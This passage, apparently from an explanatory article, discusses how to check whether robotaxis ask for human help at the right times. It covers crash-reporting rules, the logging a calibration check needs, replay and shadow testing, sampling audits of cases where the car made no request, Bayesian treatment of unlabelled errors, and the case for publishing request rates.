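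In the United States, NHTSA has required crash reports under a standing general order since 2021. The 2025 version covers certain crashes in which the driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact. It does not cover a robotaxi that blocks a junction for ten minutes without hitting anything, or a needless request for human help.

### The record a calibration check needs

For each decision, a developer needs a record of the score, the threshold, the software version, the human's answer and response time, and what happened afterwards. The record must include decisions not to ask the human. The table compares this record with the two sets of UN rules.

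| Needed for the check | Regulation 157 | 2026 rules, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises them |
|---|---|---|
| Failure score | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Threshold | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Software version | Required | Not mentioned |
| Human's answer | How the driver took over | Switching off and fallback responses, but no mention of a remote assistant's answer |
| Delay | Roughly, from two timestamps | From timestamps, if the recorder stores both events |
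| Outcome | Collisions, emergency manoeuvres and stops | The same kinds of event, with images around a trigger |
| Decisions not to ask | Not required | Not mentioned |

The software version indicates the threshold only if the threshold is fixed in the software. Waymo's staff can now mark an area as blacked out, so two cars running the same software may have different thresholds on the same evening.

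ISO 21448, the voluntary standard for harm that occurs without a fault, comes closer to requiring a calibration check. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard calls for monitoring in the field, for example to check the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. But that estimate is an average for the whole system, so it can be right even when the score is badly wrong near the threshold.

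Keeping the fuller record is feasible. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) cites a large American trial of connected-vehicle warning systems that stored sensor data ten times a second with matching video. This let analysts identify valid warnings, false warnings, missed warnings and cases where the system was right not to warn. Scores take far less space than video. At 20 bytes per decision and ten decisions a second, a car would produce 0.72 megabytes of scores an hour, so a company could keep every score and save video for a random sample.

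### The outcome nobody sees

After a takeover, nobody sees what the system would have done. In the earlier table of 100,000 crossings without help, the software gave 200 crossings a failure probability of 10%, and 60 of those failed. If the car now asks for help at all 200, and the assistants fail in 2 of every 10,000 cases, the log will almost certainly contain 200 requests and no failures.

The score was too low, since 30% of these crossings would have failed without help. But a manager who read this log might decide that the requests were needless and raise the threshold. Salako and Muhammad point out, in the case of braking, that a safe outcome after an intervention does not show that the intervention was necessary.

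When the car doesn't request a handover, the log shows how the system performed but not how a person would have. Ordinary records can therefore be used to check the system's chance of failure, *p*, below the handover threshold and the human's, *h*, above it. But the cost rule compares *p* and *h* in the same situation, where these records can be used to check only one of them.

### Replay, shadow operation and unanswered requests

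Engineers can use replay to estimate what would have happened if the person had not stepped in. They load the sensor data from before the intervention into a simulator with the same software version and let the software carry on alone. This assumes that the recording contains everything relevant and that the simulated road users react like real ones. If a police officer was outside the cameras' view, the officer will be missing from the replay, and the software may cross the simulated junction without trouble. Salako and Muhammad cite work on public-road data that modelled how other road users might have reacted, but caution that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive.

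Engineers can test the simulator on crossings where the car did not request a handover and the real outcome is known. If 54 of 1,800 crossings failed on the road but only 20 fail in the simulator, the simulator's results are too favourable. Passing this test would be weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate for crossings where the car did request a handover, because those are harder. A June proposal to amend the GTR, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation tool, so an authority would at least know where not to trust a replay.

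In shadow operation, the software plans while a person drives, without controlling the car. This is a good way to check predictions about other people, because the software's plan has no influence on what they do. If the software predicts that a cyclist will go straight on, engineers can compare that with where the cyclist went. Shadow operation is less useful for checking the plan itself, because once the plan departs from what the driver did, the recording no longer shows what the car would have met. Counting every departure as an error would also assume that the driver was always right.

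With remote assistance, the car can store its own best answer before the assistant replies. Waymo says its cars usually resolve a question before anyone answers, so many pairs of car and assistant answers may already exist. In Austin, the car's answer would have shown whether it favoured "yes" when the assistant answered "no". Agreement between the two is less informative than disagreement, because a person and a network can both misread the same dark image.

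Leaving a random share of handover requests unanswered shows what happens when no human takes over, but this is acceptable only where little can go wrong, so it provides no evidence about the failures that matter most.

### Auditing the decisions not to ask

Examining handover requests can't reveal when the car should have made one but didn't, so an auditor has to sample cases where the car made no request. Reviewers watch the recording of each case and judge whether the car needed help.

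Suppose they review 3,000 independent cases, chosen at random, and find no missed request. If the true share of missed requests among the silent cases is *m*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998%.

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share is below about 0.1%. If each review took two minutes, the whole audit would take 100 hours, which even a small fleet's operator could manage. If the reviewers found one missed request, the bound would rise to about 0.16%, and they would need to review about 4,740 cases in total, without finding a second miss, to bring it back to 0.1%.

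This bounds the share of decisions not to ask that were wrong, whereas the earlier conformal method limits the share of necessary requests that the car failed to make. Suppose a fleet makes a million decisions not to ask and 500 justified requests. A bound of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 missed requests, so the cars might have asked on only a third of the occasions when they needed help.

The bound also depends on how the auditor draws the sample. As with recorded failures, many frames from one drive count as little more than one case, and separate crossings can share a cause. If the 3,000 cases came in groups of ten that always succeeded or failed together, they would count as only 300, and the bound would be 1%. Betschinske and colleagues note that the usual statistical model for this kind of safety test, which ISO 21448 also uses in an example, assumes independent events and a constant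 rate.

In Salako and Muhammad's worst-case analysis, the confidence of an assessor who doubts independence first grows as a system runs without failure, then falls towards zero. If driving conditions persist, a long stretch without failure may mean only that the system has not yet met the conditions in which it fails. Spreading an audit's sample over many places, days and kinds of weather is therefore worth more than just making it larger. The audit's result applies only to the software and conditions in the sample.

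A random sample would contain few of the cases that matter most for the threshold. If 1% of silent decisions have scores just below it, about 30 of the 3,000 sampled will be in that range. Finding no misses among those 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the miss rate there. A better audit would draw a second sample from the cases near the threshold and either report it separately or weight the cases correctly when combining the two samples.

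Reviewers also make mistakes. If they notice only 80% of missed requests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. They will notice almost no missed requests whose cause is absent from the recording, such as the officer whom no camera recorded. An auditor could find more of these by adding police reports, complaints and footage from other vehicles, but only where such records exist.

### When the log doesn't say which kind of error occurred

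Some logs count failures without distinguishing needless interventions (false positives) from missed dangers (false negatives). In an August 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad studied how much this missing detail affects a safety claim for a monitor that either lets the planner's proposal through or intervenes.

They used conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only as much about the monitor's likely reliability as the evidence supports. The method then considers every set of prior beliefs that fits this statement, updates each one with the operating data, and reports the lowest resulting confidence. The method seems safe by design, because nobody with the same evidence and statistical model could justify less confidence.

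In the example, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. If the data contain no failures, the assessor needs the same amount of evidence whether or not the log would have recorded a failure's type.

The result changes after a single failure. Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. If the log records only "failure", the assessor needs about 10 billion more correct decisions to return to 95% confidence in the original claim. If the log records which kind of error it was, the assessor needs about 10 trillion by the same cautious method. A fleet of 3,000 cars that drive around the clock and make ten decisions a second would take about four days to make 10 billion decisions and more than ten years to make 10 trillion.

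An assessor needs more evidence when the log records which kind of error occurred, because a good monitor might make one kind very rarely. If the log identifies an error of that kind, the assessor has strong grounds to suspect that the monitor was never good. If the log records only "failure", the error may have been the more ordinary kind, and confidence falls much less. Under weaker starting assumptions, which allow that a good monitor might never make one of the two errors, a single identified failure reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no later record of success restores it.

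These are extreme cases. The figures are illustrative, not drawn from a fleet, and few assessors would hold the most sceptical beliefs the method allows. Salako and Muhammad also assume that somebody has classified every decision correctly, which is difficult when an intervention has hidden the outcome. Still, their main point is sound and applies directly to handovers. A company that adds needless and missed requests together can make a claim that looks cautious but is too optimistic.

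When failures aren't labelled by type, they recommend calculating the result for every possible split between false positives and false negatives and using the lowest. Two unlabelled failures could be two false positives, two false negatives, or one of each. Recording the type is better, and for a handover this requires recording the score, the answer and the outcome together.

### The case for publishing request rates

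None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would say how often its cars ask for help. City officials have to plan for blocked junctions and delayed ambulances, and without that figure they can't work out how quickly a queue for operators would form in a power cut.

The companies' claim of trade secrecy is partly justified, since a request rate for each city would show competitors where a company was struggling, though not how its software works. Publishing the figures six months late would make them less valuable to competitors but still useful to cities and researchers. Companies could give an authority the current figures in confidence.

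Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw records, because images show passers-by and exact times can identify a trip, but not to withhold the number of requests per 1,000 kilometres. Individual records can also be made less intrusive. Where the law requires it, data read out under Regulation 157 together with data from the crash recorder must omit the date and time and give only the interval between each entry and the crash trigger.

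May Mobility objects that companies count requests differently, so they need a common definition. It should separate the requests that a person answered from those that the car had already resolved.

Publishing only the request rate could still do harm, because a company can lower it by raising the threshold for a request. If one fleet made ten requests per 1,000 kilometres and another made two, the second would look five times more independent, even if its cars were carrying on when they should have requested a handover. An audit of silent cases, where the car made no request, would expose this, so the audit result and the request rate should be published together. Someone outside the company should choose the cases, since a company that picks its own 3,000 crossings can pick easy ones.
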